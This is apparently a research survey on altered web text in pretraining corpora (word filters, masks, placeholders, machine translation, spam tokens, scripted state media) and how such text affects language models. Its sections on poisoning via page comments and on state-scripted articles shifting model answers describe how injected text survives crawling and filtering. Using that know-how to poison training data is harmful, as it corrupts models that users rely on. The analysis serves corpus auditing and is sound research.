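*What's In My Big Data?* applied sixteen analyses to ten mostly English corpora, including C4, the Pile and RedPajama. It is several years old and doesn't cover newer corpora, but it still shows how an audit can search for the kinds of text that websites alter without measuring the alterations. Elazar and colleagues estimated that C4 had 7.6 million e-mail addresses. Their count would leave out every address that Cloudflare had replaced with "[email protected]". Their search for toxic words would also miss any word a forum had masked or swapped for a milder one.

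The paper's lists of the 10,000 most common n-grams may well include part of Cloudflare's placeholder, but it prints only the top ten of each list. One of the printed n-grams is a row of ten question marks, which occurred nine million times in C4. People type question marks for emphasis, but some software also prints one for every character it can't display. Researchers therefore need to read a frequent string in context before calling it an artifact.

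Hand audits of multilingual corpora are better suited to finding bad translations. *Chi nas dal soch el sent de legn* (2026), an audit of text in Lombard, a language of northern Italy, summarises the best-known one. In 2022 Kreutzer and colleagues examined 100 random samples from each of 205 language corpora in five public datasets. In a collection of matched English and Lombard sentences, only 12% of the pairs were usable translations. Ramponi later sampled Lombard data from three collections and found that 12.8% of it was correct.

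These audits can reveal a badly broken corpus but not a rare artifact. Even if the samples are independent, finding no affected text in 100 of them only puts the upper limit on the artifact's rate at 3%. Kreutzer and colleagues also kept their error categories simple so that people could apply them to languages they didn't speak. These people can often tell that a text is in the wrong language, but would be unlikely to notice that a filter had changed one word.

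HPLT, a European project that builds multilingual corpora, asked people to inspect documents in languages they knew. *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025) reports results for 22 languages, with 50 documents from each of four groups of crawls. On average, about 10% of the documents looked unnatural, with up to 30% in some languages. The rate in the newer Common Crawl material was roughly half that in the other groups.

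The next release, *HPLT 3.0* (Oepen, Arefev and colleagues, 2025), has larger samples, with an average of 348 documents for each of 23 languages. "Unnatural" text included very obvious machine translation, lists of search keywords and pages that were mostly boilerplate. The 95% interval for the share of unnatural documents was 0–5% for English, 13–23% for Japanese and 24–30% for Czech. But one Czech annotator marked 34% of documents as unnatural and another only 1%. The narrow Czech interval accounts for the limited number of documents but not for disagreement about what "unnatural" means. The figures also don't show how much of the unnatural text was machine-translated.

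In the Slovak audit of 2026, Šuppa and colleagues told their AI agent to look for systematic defects without naming any. In three runs, it found content farms, adult spam, Czech text labelled as Slovak and the supposed translation farm, but reported no masks, placeholders or word substitutions. This is only weak evidence that Slovak FineWeb2 has few of them, because each run read fewer than 200 documents. A random sample of 200 would miss a defect present in 0.1% of documents about four times in five. The agent could also search the text for particular strings, but this would miss any defect whose strings it didn't search for.

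Šuppa and colleagues turned the agent's findings into tests that anyone can run on future versions of the corpus. Together, the tests take 0.7 seconds for 26.5 million documents because they use only stored information such as addresses and language scores. A test for "clbuttic" would take longer because it would have to scan the text, but it would be just as easy to repeat.

The largest recent study, by Visokay and colleagues, covers more than five million pages from 2019 to 2026. It estimates that about 24% of eligible pages in the August 2026 crawl contained text that language models had written or edited. Some of those pages may be machine translations, but the study doesn't separate them from other AI-written text.

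| Audit | Altered text it could have detected | Altered text it did not look for |
|---|---|---|
| Elazar and colleagues | Common placeholders and long rows of symbols | Substitutions, short masks, translated pages |
| Kreutzer and colleagues | Poor translations | Word filters, placeholders |
| Oepen and colleagues | Very obvious machine translation | Word filters, placeholders, good translations |
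| Šuppa and colleagues | Networks of translated sites, and any string the agent chose to search for | No specific type, since the brief named none |
| Visokay and colleagues | Some translations by language models | Word filters, placeholders, older machine translation |

None of these audits gives a figure for text changed by word filters. A corpus with a low defect rate in any of them could still contain many such changes, because a page with "darn" in place of "damn" would pass as normal.

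### How much forum text reaches a corpus

How much text from filtered forums ends up in training data depends on the extractor as well as on the number of such forums. Some extractors were designed for newspaper articles and look for the one block of the page that contains the article. One of them, when given a forum thread, kept a single post and dropped the rest. If a filter had changed words only in the dropped posts, the corpus would contain none of those changes.

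Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, measured how much of the text that visitors add to other people's web pages survives crawling, extraction and filtering. Their method, called HalfLife, estimates the share that gets through each stage:

- **Crawling.** They found comments on 3.4% of 181,857 pages from a late-2025 Common Crawl release.
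- **Extraction.** They replaced the comments with test comments and ran an extractor called Resiliparse, which kept 71.9% of them.
- **Filtering.** When the original comments were left in place, 7.2% of those that survived extraction also passed the filters, which came from the *Olmo 3* pipeline.

Multiplying the three shares gives about 0.18% of crawled pages, or 5% of pages with comments. The filters passed a slightly smaller share of the test comments, 5.5%. Graf and colleagues report that rules for features such as length, symbols and repetition passed 28.8% of the test comments, a check for English passed 40.4% of those, and a quality classifier passed 47.1% of the comments that passed both. A multilingual corpus could keep considerably more, because its filters would not include the English check.

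We can learn little about forums from these figures, because 85.2% of the pages with comments used WordPress, which is mainly software for blogs and other non-forum websites. Only 0.4% used phpBB and 0.3% vBulletin, which are forum software. Extractors may treat forum posts quite differently from blog comments, because the posts are the main text of the page, while comments can be discarded without losing the article. The filters also keep or remove whole pages, so a blog comment may survive because of the article above it, whereas a forum thread has to pass on its posts alone.

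An analyst could adapt the method to forums by saving some thread pages, adding a different nonsense word to each post and running the corpus's extractor on them. The nonsense words in the output would show which posts the extractor kept. Each forum software package needs its own test, since a layout that works with one extractor may fail with another.

Filtering a corpus can also change its proportion of altered text. Suppose a crawl contains 1,000 forum threads, 100 of them from forums that replace swear words. If a blocklist like C4's removes 60% of the unaltered threads but only 10% of the altered ones, 360 unaltered and 90 altered threads remain. The altered share has doubled from 10% to 20%. A survey of live forums would not show this increase, so the analyst should sample the finished corpus.

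A general sample would contain very few forum pages, however. If 3.4% of pages have comments and 0.7% of those run on phpBB or vBulletin, the two packages account for about one crawled page in 4,000. A random sample of 3,000 pages would contain fewer than one such page on average. Other forum packages would add more, but probably too few for a reliable estimate.

Sampling forums separately works better than relying on a general sample. Web addresses help to identify forum pages, since phpBB thread addresses usually contain "viewtopic.php" and older vBulletin ones contain "showthread.php". The analyst can then estimate the share of altered documents among forum pages and multiply it by the forums' share of the corpus. If 10% of forum documents show signs of a filter and forums supply 0.1% of all documents, filtered forum documents make up 0.01% of the corpus. A general sample of 3,000 documents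 would contain none of them about three times in four.

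## Testing the effect with controlled training runs

An estimate that filtered forums supply 0.01% of a corpus doesn't measure their effect on a model. That effect probably depends less on their share of the corpus than on how much clean text the corpus contains about the same things.

### What next-token training predicts

During training, a model gives a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token. Suppose a context occurs 100 times in a corpus and a mask follows it 20 times. A model that gives the mask a probability of 20% has an average loss of 0.50 on the choice between a mask and a word. The average loss is 0.64 at 5% and 0.69 at 50%. Training therefore pushes the model's probability towards the true share.

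That share depends on which sites the context comes from:

P(mask | context) = Σₛ P(s | context) × rₛ

Here s is a kind of site, P(s | context) is the probability that text with this context comes from that kind of site, and rₛ is the rate at which such a site shows a mask at this point.

Imagine a sentence that breaks off just before a swear word. There is a 20% chance that it comes from a forum that always masks the word, and an 80% chance that it comes from somewhere that never does. The probability of a mask is

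0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 20%.

Suppose the prompt also names the forum, and the name is 100 times as common on the forum's own pages as elsewhere. Without the name, the odds that the text came from the forum were 1 to 4. The name multiplies those odds by 100, to 25 to 1, so the probability of a mask rises to 25/26, or 96%. If the prompt is instead written in the style of a novel, and that style is 50 times rarer on the forum than elsewhere, the odds fall to 1 to 200 and the probability to 0.5%.

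The model's output also depends on how the software picks tokens. If it draws them at random according to their probabilities, one continuation in five will have a mask after the neutral prompt. But some software always takes the most probable token. If the other 80% is split evenly among five swear words, each has only 16%, so this software always picks the mask, which has 20%. A fixed-length mask has this advantage because it is the same for every word on the filter's list, so the probability from all those words is added together.

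The formula describes a model that has learned its corpus perfectly, which real models only approximate. Many corpora also leave the site's name out of the text, so the model has to infer the kind of site from jargon, user names or masks earlier in the thread.

### Habits, errors and gaps

Where unaltered text on a subject is plentiful, the formula predicts that whether a model reproduces an alteration will depend on the kind of site it is imitating. For example, a model can learn what "damn" means from novels, film subtitles and unfiltered forums, and also learn that some forums replace the word with asterisks. The two lessons need not interfere with each other, as long as the prompt indicates which kind of site to imitate.

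The problem is worse when nearly all the text on a subject comes from altered pages. Suppose a game has a character called Cassia, and its players all talk on one forum, where a filter changes "ass" to "butt". If 98% of the mentions in the corpus read "Cbuttia", the model will prefer that name after almost any prompt about the game. Naming another website in the prompt hardly helps, because the model has seen almost nothing about the game from other websites. If the forum masks the letters instead, the corpus has "C\*\*\*ia" and the name is missing.

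A large model might still work out "Cassia", having seen the same filter damage other words. The formula can't show how often it would succeed, because it only describes which tokens follow a context in the corpus.

### The paired-corpus experiment

The direct test is to train models on the same documents with and without the rewriting. The documents could come from forums that have never used a filter, or from forum owners who can supply the stored originals. A program then applies a real forum's word list to make the altered versions.

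| Version of the corpus | Change to the forum posts | What a comparison with the original would show |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None | The baseline |
| Substitution | Each listed word becomes one fixed replacement | The effect of an invisible change |
| Mask | The same words become "\*\*\*\*" | The effect of a visible change |
| Scattered errors | Equally many words, chosen at random, become random words | Whether it matters that a filter is consistent |
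| Placeholder | Each e-mail address becomes "[email protected]" | Whether models lose facts or only pick up a phrase |
| Translation | A program translates each post into another language and back | The effect of rewriting every sentence |

The experiment needs to vary both the altered share of the whole corpus, which could run from 0.01% to 10%, and the altered share of the mentions of one particular thing, which matters more according to the formula. A single training run can test many values of the second share if the researchers add invented people and places to the corpus. Some names would have 100 mentions and others 1,000, with 0%, 50%, 90%, 99% or 100% of them altered. At 99%, a name with 1,000 mentions has ten clean ones, while a name with 100 mentions has one. Comparing the two would show whether a model needs a certain share of clean mentions or just a certain number.

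Training models of three or four sizes, from around 60 million to two billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), would show whether the effect grows or shrinks with scale. Both models in each pair should train on the documents in the same order and start from the same random values. The researchers should repeat each pair with several sets of starting values, since small differences between two runs can arise by chance.

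The main measures would be:

- **Loss on clean text**, with separate figures for the words on the filter's list and for everything else. If those words make up one token in 10,000 and the loss on them rises by 3, the overall average rises by only 0.0003. Nobody would notice that in a normal training report.
- **Factual recall**, tested by asking for the invented names with a neutral prompt, a prompt that names the filtered forum and one that names a different site.
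- **Output style**, measured by sampling a thousand continuations of each prompt and counting masks, replacements and placeholders. The researchers could then compare the counts with the formula's predictions.

No one appears to have published this experiment for forum word filters or Cloudflare's placeholder. Researchers have run parts of it on other kinds of text, and the closest work used hospital records.

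### Hospital records with masks and substitutes

Hospitals have to hide personal details before they share patients' records, so in MIMIC-III, a widely used collection from a hospital in Boston, bracketed labels with asterisks replace names, dates and places. In *Enhancing Clinical Models with Pseudo Data for De-identification*, Landes, Chaise and colleagues (2025) made a second version that replaced the labels with randomly chosen but realistic details. The 11.2 million replacements make up about 2% of that version's tokens. They then further trained four existing models, with 125 million to 561 million parameters, on each version. These models fill gaps in a text instead of predicting the next token.

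The masks changed what the models wrote. When the researchers hid the name after "Dr." in one record, the large RoBERTa model trained on masked records filled the gap with an asterisk, while its counterpart filled it with "Jones". For a missing admission date, the first model produced a bracket and stray digits, and the second produced a plausible date. The formula predicts this sort of behaviour when every document has masks.

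Masks and substitutes gave nearly the same scores on a practical task. After training to find personal details in a different set of records, the large RoBERTa model had an average F1 of 0.984 with masks and 0.982 with substitutes, while the large XLM-RoBERTa model had 0.977 and 0.980. But that task only requires a model to recognise a name, not to know which name is right. The study also couldn't measure lost facts, because neither version contained the true names.

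For *Downstream Task Performance of BERT Models Pre-Trained Using Automatically De-Identified Clinical Data*, Vakili, Lamproudis and colleagues (2022) had the original text, 17.9 gigabytes of records from a hospital in Stockholm. They compared a model trained on the unaltered records with one trained on records in which a program had replaced personal details with invented ones. For another model, they deleted every sentence that contained such a detail, which removed 13.65% of the sentences.

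Like a word filter, the program sometimes replaced the wrong words. About 15% of the places it found were not places, and more than half of the ages were not ages. Based on the error rate measured for each type of detail, roughly nine million of the 84 million items found were probably replaced wrongly in some way. Even so, the model trained on the text with replacements did about as well across six medical tasks as the one trained on the original text. The model trained without the deleted sentences was noticeably worse at only one task, finding personal details.

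This is the best available evidence that automatic substitution can be harmless, but the substitutes varied. A name might become "Andersson" in one place and "Lindberg" in another, so the errors did not form a single false pattern. A forum filter, by contrast, turns "Cassia" into "Cbuttia" every time. The tasks also concerned things like diagnoses and drug reactions, which seldom depend on the replaced words.

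### Random noise and unfiltered web pages

Models can tolerate a fair amount of random noise in their training data. In *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained models with 124 million parameters on eight billion tokens of web text mixed with random tokens. The loss on clean text rose by about 0.2% with 5% noise and by about 1% with 20% noise.

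Their explanation starts from a mixture much like the one above. If α is the share of noise, the training data follow

P(mixed) = α × P(noise) + (1 − α) × P(clean).

They assume that noise and clean text never share a context. After a string of gibberish, a model can predict more gibberish without changing its predictions for normal sentences. Site-level rewriting breaks this assumption. "The printer is a piece of" may be followed by a swear word on one site and a mask on another, and the text before that phrase may look the same on both.

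One of their results suggests that patterned noise needs separate tests. When the random tokens clustered in one part of the vocabulary, the model learned the noise more easily and its loss on clean text rose less. Yet average accuracy on four text-classification tasks fell from 71.2% to 69.8% when the researchers put a simple classifier on top of the model, though it didn't fall with a more flexible classifier. A filter's output is even more regular than this noise, so a low loss alone wouldn't prove that the output does no harm.

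The strongest claim for harmlessness comes from a much larger set of experiments at Stanford. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) concludes that, with enough computing power, it is best not to filter the data at all. The researchers trained models with 15 million to 7 billion parameters on random samples of Common Crawl, which ranged from 670 million to 10 billion tokens. A model could read its sample many times. On the smallest sample, they compared the unfiltered text with five filtered versions, which kept between 2% and 50% of it.

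The smallest model did worse when trained on the unfiltered text and showed no sign of catching up with four of the filtered versions. From 330 million parameters upwards, the unfiltered text gave better results once training had gone on long enough. The researchers then deliberately added junk. Documents with their words in random order eventually improved the 330-million-parameter model, even when there was several times as much shuffled text as ordinary text. Shuffling "The capital of France is Paris" still leaves "France" near "Paris", so a large enough model can learn something from it.

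The result applies only with very large amounts of computing. Mohri and colleagues project that, for a 240-trillion-token collection, training would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations before unfiltered data beat data filtered with a common set of rules. That is some 2,000 times the largest training run in their comparison. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) found a similar trend in models trained for a single pass over their data. Keeping the top 3% of documents worked best on small computing budgets, and looser filtering overtook it as budgets grew. The shift was much more gradual when a model of fixed size was trained on more tokens.

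These studies give good reason not to discard a whole forum because of its asterisks. They provide less evidence about the effect of the asterisks themselves, because the filters removed whole documents and none of the studies compared a page with its unaltered original. Both Common Crawl and the filtered versions presumably contained many altered pages.

The Stanford paper also describes two situations in which bad text should do harm. One is when the text looks normal but is wrong. The researchers expect a model that reads "The capital of France is Copenhagen" often enough to learn the wrong capital. They argue that such text is rare in Common Crawl. In a small check on four school and university subjects, pages supporting the right answer to a question outnumbered those contradicting it by more than ten to one. But they found the pages by searching for keywords, so they would have missed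 any page on which a filter had changed the keyword.

The other is a position where the preceding text doesn't yet show what kind of document it is. Adding shuffled documents improved the average loss but not the loss on a document's first token, which has no earlier text to show whether the document is shuffled. A word filter could cause this problem anywhere in a post, because a filtered forum may look like an unfiltered one until the first word on the filter's list.

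### When a subject disappears

Token-level filtering is the closest test of what happens when altered pages cover nearly a whole subject. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to make models that know little medicine but remain good at everything else. They used a classifier to mark the medical tokens in educational web pages, then trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on those pages. One version left the medical tokens in the text but did not train the models to predict them. Another version also replaced those tokens with a special "hidden" token.

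Hiding the tokens raised the largest model's loss on medical text to that of an ordinary model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute. Removing whole medical documents was far less effective, raising the loss only to that of an ordinary model trained with about 1/30 of the compute. The models trained on token-filtered text scored close to chance on two medical exams. They were slightly worse at biology, but not measurably worse at subjects further from medicine.

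So a model can lose knowledge of a subject even though the pages around it remain in the corpus. The loss grew with model size, because larger models gained less from the filtered text than they would have from unfiltered text. This is the strongest evidence that masking can remove knowledge, but Rathi and Radford tried to hide every medical phrase in the corpus. A forum filter is much cruder, since it hides single words on some sites and leaves the explanations around them.

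To test the effect of labelling errors, they started from their best classifier, whose error rate was about 11%, and flipped some of its labels at random, so that more medical tokens escaped the filter. Even a small increase in the error rate made the filtering much less effective. If a few escaped passages can preserve so much, a model will probably still learn a word that one forum masks but a thousand other sites print in full.

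Website masking also differs from Rathi and Radford's experiment in what a model learns to write. They did not train their models to predict the hidden token, so the models had no reason to produce it. Corpus builders normally treat a website's asterisks like any other text, so a model learns to write them. A forum's mask may therefore damage a model's knowledge less than this experiment did, but damage its style more.

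### Training on translated text

Models trained on machine-translated text can do well, even though translation changes every sentence. For *MultiSynt/MT*, Idahl, Tiedemann and colleagues (2026) translated about 100 billion tokens of high-quality English web text into 36 languages. They then trained models with 2.15 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, some on the translations and others on web text collected in the target languages.

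The models trained on translations scored about 15% higher on standard tests than the other models, averaged over Danish, Dutch, Italian, Portuguese and Swedish. After 28 billion tokens, they had matched the other models' final score. But the English source text was better material, and the study can't separate the benefit of good sources from the effect of translating them. Many of the tests were also translated from English. Each model was trained only once, so the study doesn't measure chance variation.

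Models trained on local text, however, did better throughout training on tests written by Norwegians, which involved completing idioms and answering quiz questions from the national broadcaster. Text translated from English contains few Norwegian idioms and few of the facts in the quiz because English authors had no reason to include them. On Norwegian versions of two English tests of common sense and science, models trained on translated text scored higher later in training.

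Standard tests also missed differences in style. The study trained Swedish models on the output of three translation systems of different quality, and their test scores were almost identical. When another language model compared the fluency of their writing, the models trained on better translations did better. This method showed no disadvantage for models trained on translations compared with models trained on local text. Human raters preferred the local-text models more often in five of six languages, but they made only 482 judgments in all, more than half of them for Swedish.

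These results are too encouraging to apply directly to translated websites, because Idahl and colleagues chose good documents and translated them with systems they had tested. The web translations that Thompson and colleagues examined came largely from trivial articles, and their quality fell as the number of languages a text appeared in rose. The experiment shows that translation need not ruin a corpus, but a fair test of plug-in pages would have to use the articles and translation systems that those sites use, and include the smallest languages, which the training runs left out.

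### Scripted and censored sources

State-controlled news is not site-level rewriting, but it shows what consistent wording can do. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, gave an existing model, Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, further training on Chinese documents of three kinds:

- newspaper articles that the government had scripted
- other articles from state-controlled media, matched by subject and date
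- a random sample of Chinese web pages

They then asked 144 questions about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave an answer more favourable to the government than the original model did almost 80% of the time. The other two sets of documents also made the answers more favourable, but less so. Because the matched articles covered similar events, the subject matter alone can't explain the difference. The effect was strongest in Chinese and weaker in languages that share fewer characters with it.

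The 80% measures how often the answer was more favourable, not by how much. The exposure was also unusually concentrated, because the model's original training included little Chinese and its further training used only these documents. Normal training would mix them with other text. Still, a few thousand documents were enough to change a model's answers on a subject it had learned about mainly from other languages. A filter that consistently changes a name in a small language might also affect a model's answers through relatively few documents.

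The study also shows that a low overall share can hide much higher shares on some topics. In a large open web corpus, 1.64% of the Chinese documents shared long passages with state-scripted or state-selected news, but the share was as high as 24% among documents that mentioned certain political leaders and institutions. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so blocking those sites would miss most of the copies. In small languages, even the overall share can be large. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) reports that state media supply up to 17.8% of web text in Uyghur.

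These training runs did not separately test what happens when censorship removes text. A paired experiment could do so by deleting posts that contain terms on a real Chinese platform's censorship list. Questioning finished models is a poor substitute, because a refusal may come from restrictions on the model's answers and not from a gap in the training text. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* explains that Chinese rules require companies to restrict what their models say about sensitive subjects.

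### The case for harmlessness and the case for harm

There is a strong case that word filters are harmless for common English words. Filters alter only a small share of the training text containing these words, which leaves many clean examples. Even the much heavier noise in the experiments barely affected the average loss, and hospital records full of wrong substitutions were still useful training text. On this view, the main problem with a forum's word filter is that the model sometimes makes the same changes in its own output.

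The argument that altered text harms models depends on subjects and languages with little clean text. A filter makes the same error every time, so a model trained on its output learns something false, which doesn't happen with random noise. Average scores are also a poor measure of this harm. Models trained on translations had the higher average on standard tests in five languages, but in a sixth, Norwegian, they did worse on idioms and on quiz questions from the national broadcaster.

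In the Stanford experiments, larger models coped better with junk, but in the medical experiments they lost more from hidden text. These results can both be true, because a larger model has more room to store useless patterns without disturbing useful ones, but the extra room doesn't help it learn a fact that its corpus doesn't contain. If this explanation is right, making models larger should eventually solve the problem of extra junk but not the problem of missing words, unless the models learn to infer what a filter has hidden.

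Until somebody runs the paired experiment, the altered share of each word's mentions probably predicts the risk better than the altered share of the whole corpus. An analyst can often calculate it from two index searches, one for each spelling. If a corpus has two million instances of "medieval" and 2,000 of "medireview", the altered share is 0.1%, and a model will hardly ever write the wrong form unless the prompt calls for it. If the same corpus has 1,960 instances of "Cbuttia" and 40 of "Cassia", the altered share is 98%, and the model has probably learned the wrong name, even though the filter changed fewer words.

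## Tracing altered text in a finished model

The altered share of a word's mentions is easy to calculate when the corpus is open to search. Most companies that build leading models keep their corpora private, so an analyst has to look for evidence of altered text in the model itself. The model's vocabulary is often public even when the corpus isn't. Some companies also publish the model's parameters, and anyone can question a chatbot.

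### How junk gets into a vocabulary

Developers build many vocabularies by byte-pair encoding, which Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) summarise in *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens*:

1. Take a sample of text and split it into words, usually at the spaces.
2. Break each word into bytes, the first entries in the vocabulary.
3. Count every pair of neighbouring tokens and merge the most common pair into a new token.
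4. Repeat step 3 until the vocabulary reaches its planned size.

Suppose a tiny sample contains "the" 30 times and "@#&" 40 times. The pairs "@#" and "#&" each occur 40 times, while "th" and "he" each occur 30 times. The procedure first merges "@" with "#", then merges the result with "&", so "@#&" becomes a token before "the" does. Only the total number of occurrences matters, so forty copies in one file count as much as one copy in each of forty files.

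If the developer cleans the corpus after building the vocabulary, the junk disappears from the training text but its token stays in the vocabulary. A token that the model hardly saw in training, and therefore handles oddly, is called a glitch token. The best-known example is " SolidGoldMagikarp" in the vocabulary of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. It is the name of a Reddit user and apparently came from threads in which people count upwards one number at a time.

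Ordinary text can also produce rare tokens, because byte-pair encoding builds long words from shorter pieces and keeps the pieces. In GPT-2's vocabulary, " practition" is token 17,629, " practitioners" is 24,068 and " practitioner" is 32,110. Once the full words had their own tokens, the tokenizer seldom used " practition". A search of OpenWebText, a public recreation of GPT-2's training data, found only 13 uses of it, mostly in misspellings such as "practitioneers", in "practitioning" and in words broken across lines.

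Token numbers follow the order of the merges, so they help identify such leftovers. " TheNitrome" is token 42,089 and " TheNitromeFan", another Reddit user name, is 42,090. The shorter string evidently occurred only rarely outside the longer one. Close numbers can also point to a shared source. "natureconservancy" and "assetsadobe" are two numbers apart, and both seem to come from the same conservation charity's website.

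Some tokens come from text that a website inserted. The vocabulary of OpenAI's GPT-4o (2024) includes 風吹けば名無し, roughly "nameless when the wind blows". This phrase works like a signature string because the baseball boards of the Japanese forum 2channel used to show it as the name of anyone who hadn't entered one.

Many altered forms leave no such token. A tokenizer that splits text at spaces can't have a single token for "[email protected]". GPT-2's tokenizer also separates letters from symbols, so it can't have one for "f\*\*\*" either. A token for "darn" isn't evidence of a word filter.

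### The "@#&" token

GPT-2's vocabulary also has a token for "@#&", number 48,193 of about 50,000. The string occurs in 25 of the 20,610 chunks that make up OpenWebText. In 24 of them it occurs once, as a mask for profanity (as in "f@#&ing"), which at first seems to explain the token.

The remaining chunk contains "!@#&" 3,299 times, all in one program file. The code is for ComputerCraft, a mod that adds programmable computers to the game Minecraft. The file seems to be an installer that packs many smaller files into one. The string appears exactly where each line of code should end, so somebody probably used it as a stand-in for a line break, perhaps because it was unlikely to occur in the code.

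Masks account for 96% of the chunks with "@#&" but only 24 of its 3,323 occurrences, or 0.7%. Since byte-pair encoding counts occurrences, the token probably came from the single program file, so it is not good evidence of widespread masking.

This explanation is only probable. OpenWebText is a recreation, and the text OpenAI used may have contained more masks or other copies of the file. The idea that OpenAI removed the file before training is also a guess. The token does prove that the string was frequent in the text used to build the vocabulary. To find out why, the analyst has to look up the string in an open corpus of similar age and count both its occurrences and the documents that contain it.

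### How an accent becomes a run of "ÃÂ"

GPT-2 has several tokens made entirely of "ÃÂ" repeated. They come from software that reads text with the wrong character set, the table that maps bytes to characters. UTF-8, the usual standard on the web, stores "é" as two bytes, C3 and A9. The older Latin-1 set uses one byte per character, with C3 for "Ã" and A9 for "©", so a program that reads UTF-8 as Latin-1 turns "café" into "cafÃ©".

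If the program saves this result as UTF-8 and another program makes the same mistake, the damage grows:

| Round | Bytes of the last letter | Read as Latin-1 | What a reader sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C3 A9 | Ã, © | cafÃ© |
| 2 | C3 83 C2 A9 | Ã, (control), Â, © | cafÃÂ© |
| 3 | C3 83 C2 83 C3 82 C2 A9 | Ã, (control), Â, (control), Ã, (control), Â, © | cafÃÂÃÂ© |

The control characters are invisible, and later software often deletes them. Every round doubles the number of characters, so they can fill a page after relatively few rounds.

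On one page of the Internet Archive's website, archive.org, a single apostrophe in "Ave Maria" had become 196,609 characters: 32,768 copies of "ÃÂ", one "¢" and another 65,536 copies of "ÃÂ". A curly apostrophe, which takes three bytes in UTF-8, becomes exactly this string after eighteen rounds of being misread and saved again, once the control characters are removed. Any program that repeatedly edits or passes on text with mismatched encoding settings could have caused this. It isn't clear whether the archive, a browser or the uploader's software was at fault.

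Byte-pair encoding then joined each run to a copy of itself, which gave GPT-2 tokens for runs of 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 characters. All 9,468 uses of the 64-character token in OpenWebText came from archive.org. In this case, the vocabulary correctly indicates the kind of damage, and checking it against an open corpus identifies the website.

Such tokens may do little harm in the middle of ordinary text. In a few trials, GPT-2 continued "Paris is the capital of" about as well with a long run of "ÃÂ" before "capital" as without it. But "ertodd", a fragment from cryptocurrency spam, made some continuations turn to Bitcoin. Asking a model to repeat or explain a token is a better way to find out whether it has learned that token.

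### Spam in OpenAI's newer vocabulary

Zhang and colleagues had six experts label more than 1,600 Chinese tokens of three or more characters from the vocabulary that GPT-4o introduced. The experts judged 773 of them (46.6%) to be polluted, mostly by gambling (27.7%) and adult content (13.2%). By the same definition, the share was 1% in Alibaba's Qwen models, 0.17% in DeepSeek-V3 and zero in the older GPT-4.

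| Model | Repeats normal tokens | Repeats polluted tokens | Explains normal tokens | Explains polluted tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (older vocabulary) | 100% | 100% | 86.1% | 72.2% |
| GPT-4o | 96.0% | 54.2% | 88.0% | 43.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 96.7% | 51.7% | 90.2% | 46.2% |

The older model could repeat the same strings because its tokenizer broke them into smaller, more familiar pieces. GPT-5 and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models use the same vocabulary as GPT-4o.

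Spammers had added some of this text to other people's pages. In mC4, a multilingual web corpus, the researchers found a Chinese news page with normal articles in the middle and gambling phrases at the top and bottom. One phrase occurred 67 times. Anyone counting news sites would have classed the page as clean.

They also tried to estimate how common a string was from its token number alone. They built vocabularies from open corpora, where they could count everything, and fitted a curve of the form

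frequency = a × (token number)^b,

where b is negative, so frequency falls as the number rises. Applied to mC4, the method estimated that 3.13% of the Chinese text was polluted. The true figure was 2.14%.

The researchers estimated that pages connected with one adult-film performer made up about 0.5% of GPT-4o's Chinese training text, but they had no true figure to compare this with. When they mixed such pages into an open corpus at that rate, her name received token number 181,497, close to its number in GPT-4o's vocabulary, 185,946. A share of 0.5% could therefore explain the token's position, assuming that OpenAI's other text resembled the open corpus. The estimate is for the text used to build the vocabulary, and OpenAI may have cleaned that text before training the model.

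They also report that the name appears about 2.6 times as often as 您好 (a polite "hello"), a figure that is easy to misread. The formula they cite weights each token by its size in bytes, and the name has five characters while the greeting has two. The two token numbers are almost the same, so nearly all of the 2.6 seems to come from the difference in length.

### Looking inside an open-weight model

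When OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, outsiders could examine its embeddings as well as its vocabulary. An embedding is the list of numbers a model uses to represent a token. An independent study published that September measured the size of each embedding, which is the square root of the sum of the squared numbers. For example, an embedding made up of the numbers 2, 1 and 2 would have a size of 3.

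About 936 tokens had embeddings with sizes around 2, while the largest exceeded 240. These 936 included tokens that OpenAI had reserved for special purposes and bytes that never appear in valid UTF-8 text. The study's explanation is weight decay, a common part of training that shrinks a model's parameters slightly at every step. Nothing offsets this shrinkage for a token that never occurs in the training data.

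Spam phrases from Chinese lottery and adult sites had some of the largest embeddings among tokens outside the basic Latin character set, with sizes of about 195 to 213. Embeddings of common English tokens such as " code" and "The" had sizes above 230. The study did not firmly explain why the spam embeddings were so large. If the model had never seen those tokens, weight decay should have shrunk their embeddings.

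Readers of the study objected to embedding size as a measure. One pointed out that many things affect it, so the researcher should change parts of the model and observe the effect before drawing conclusions. The weight-decay explanation also depends on details of training that the study hadn't established. Some models use the same embedding to read a token and to predict it, so training keeps adjusting the embedding even if the token never occurs, because the model learns not to predict it. Earlier work on GPT-2 and GPT-3 had found glitch tokens close to the average of all embeddings, whereas the large embeddings in gpt-oss were far from the average, so no single measurement seems to identify glitch tokens in every model.

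The study also questioned the models. When asked to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population", GPT-5 replied with a Malayalam word that apparently means "people". The main test used Chinese tokens with the largest embeddings. Five OpenAI models each had four chances to translate every token into English and name its language. Claude 4, a model from another company, always answered correctly, so the tokens did have a recognisable meaning.

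Of the 49 tokens in the published results, GPT-5 translated 18 correctly in all four attempts and got 19 wrong in all four. A correct translation is fairly good evidence that the token occurred in training, because the model receives the token as a single unit and can't read its characters. A wrong answer is much weaker evidence that the token was absent, because the model may have seen it too rarely to learn its meaning, and four attempts is a small sample.

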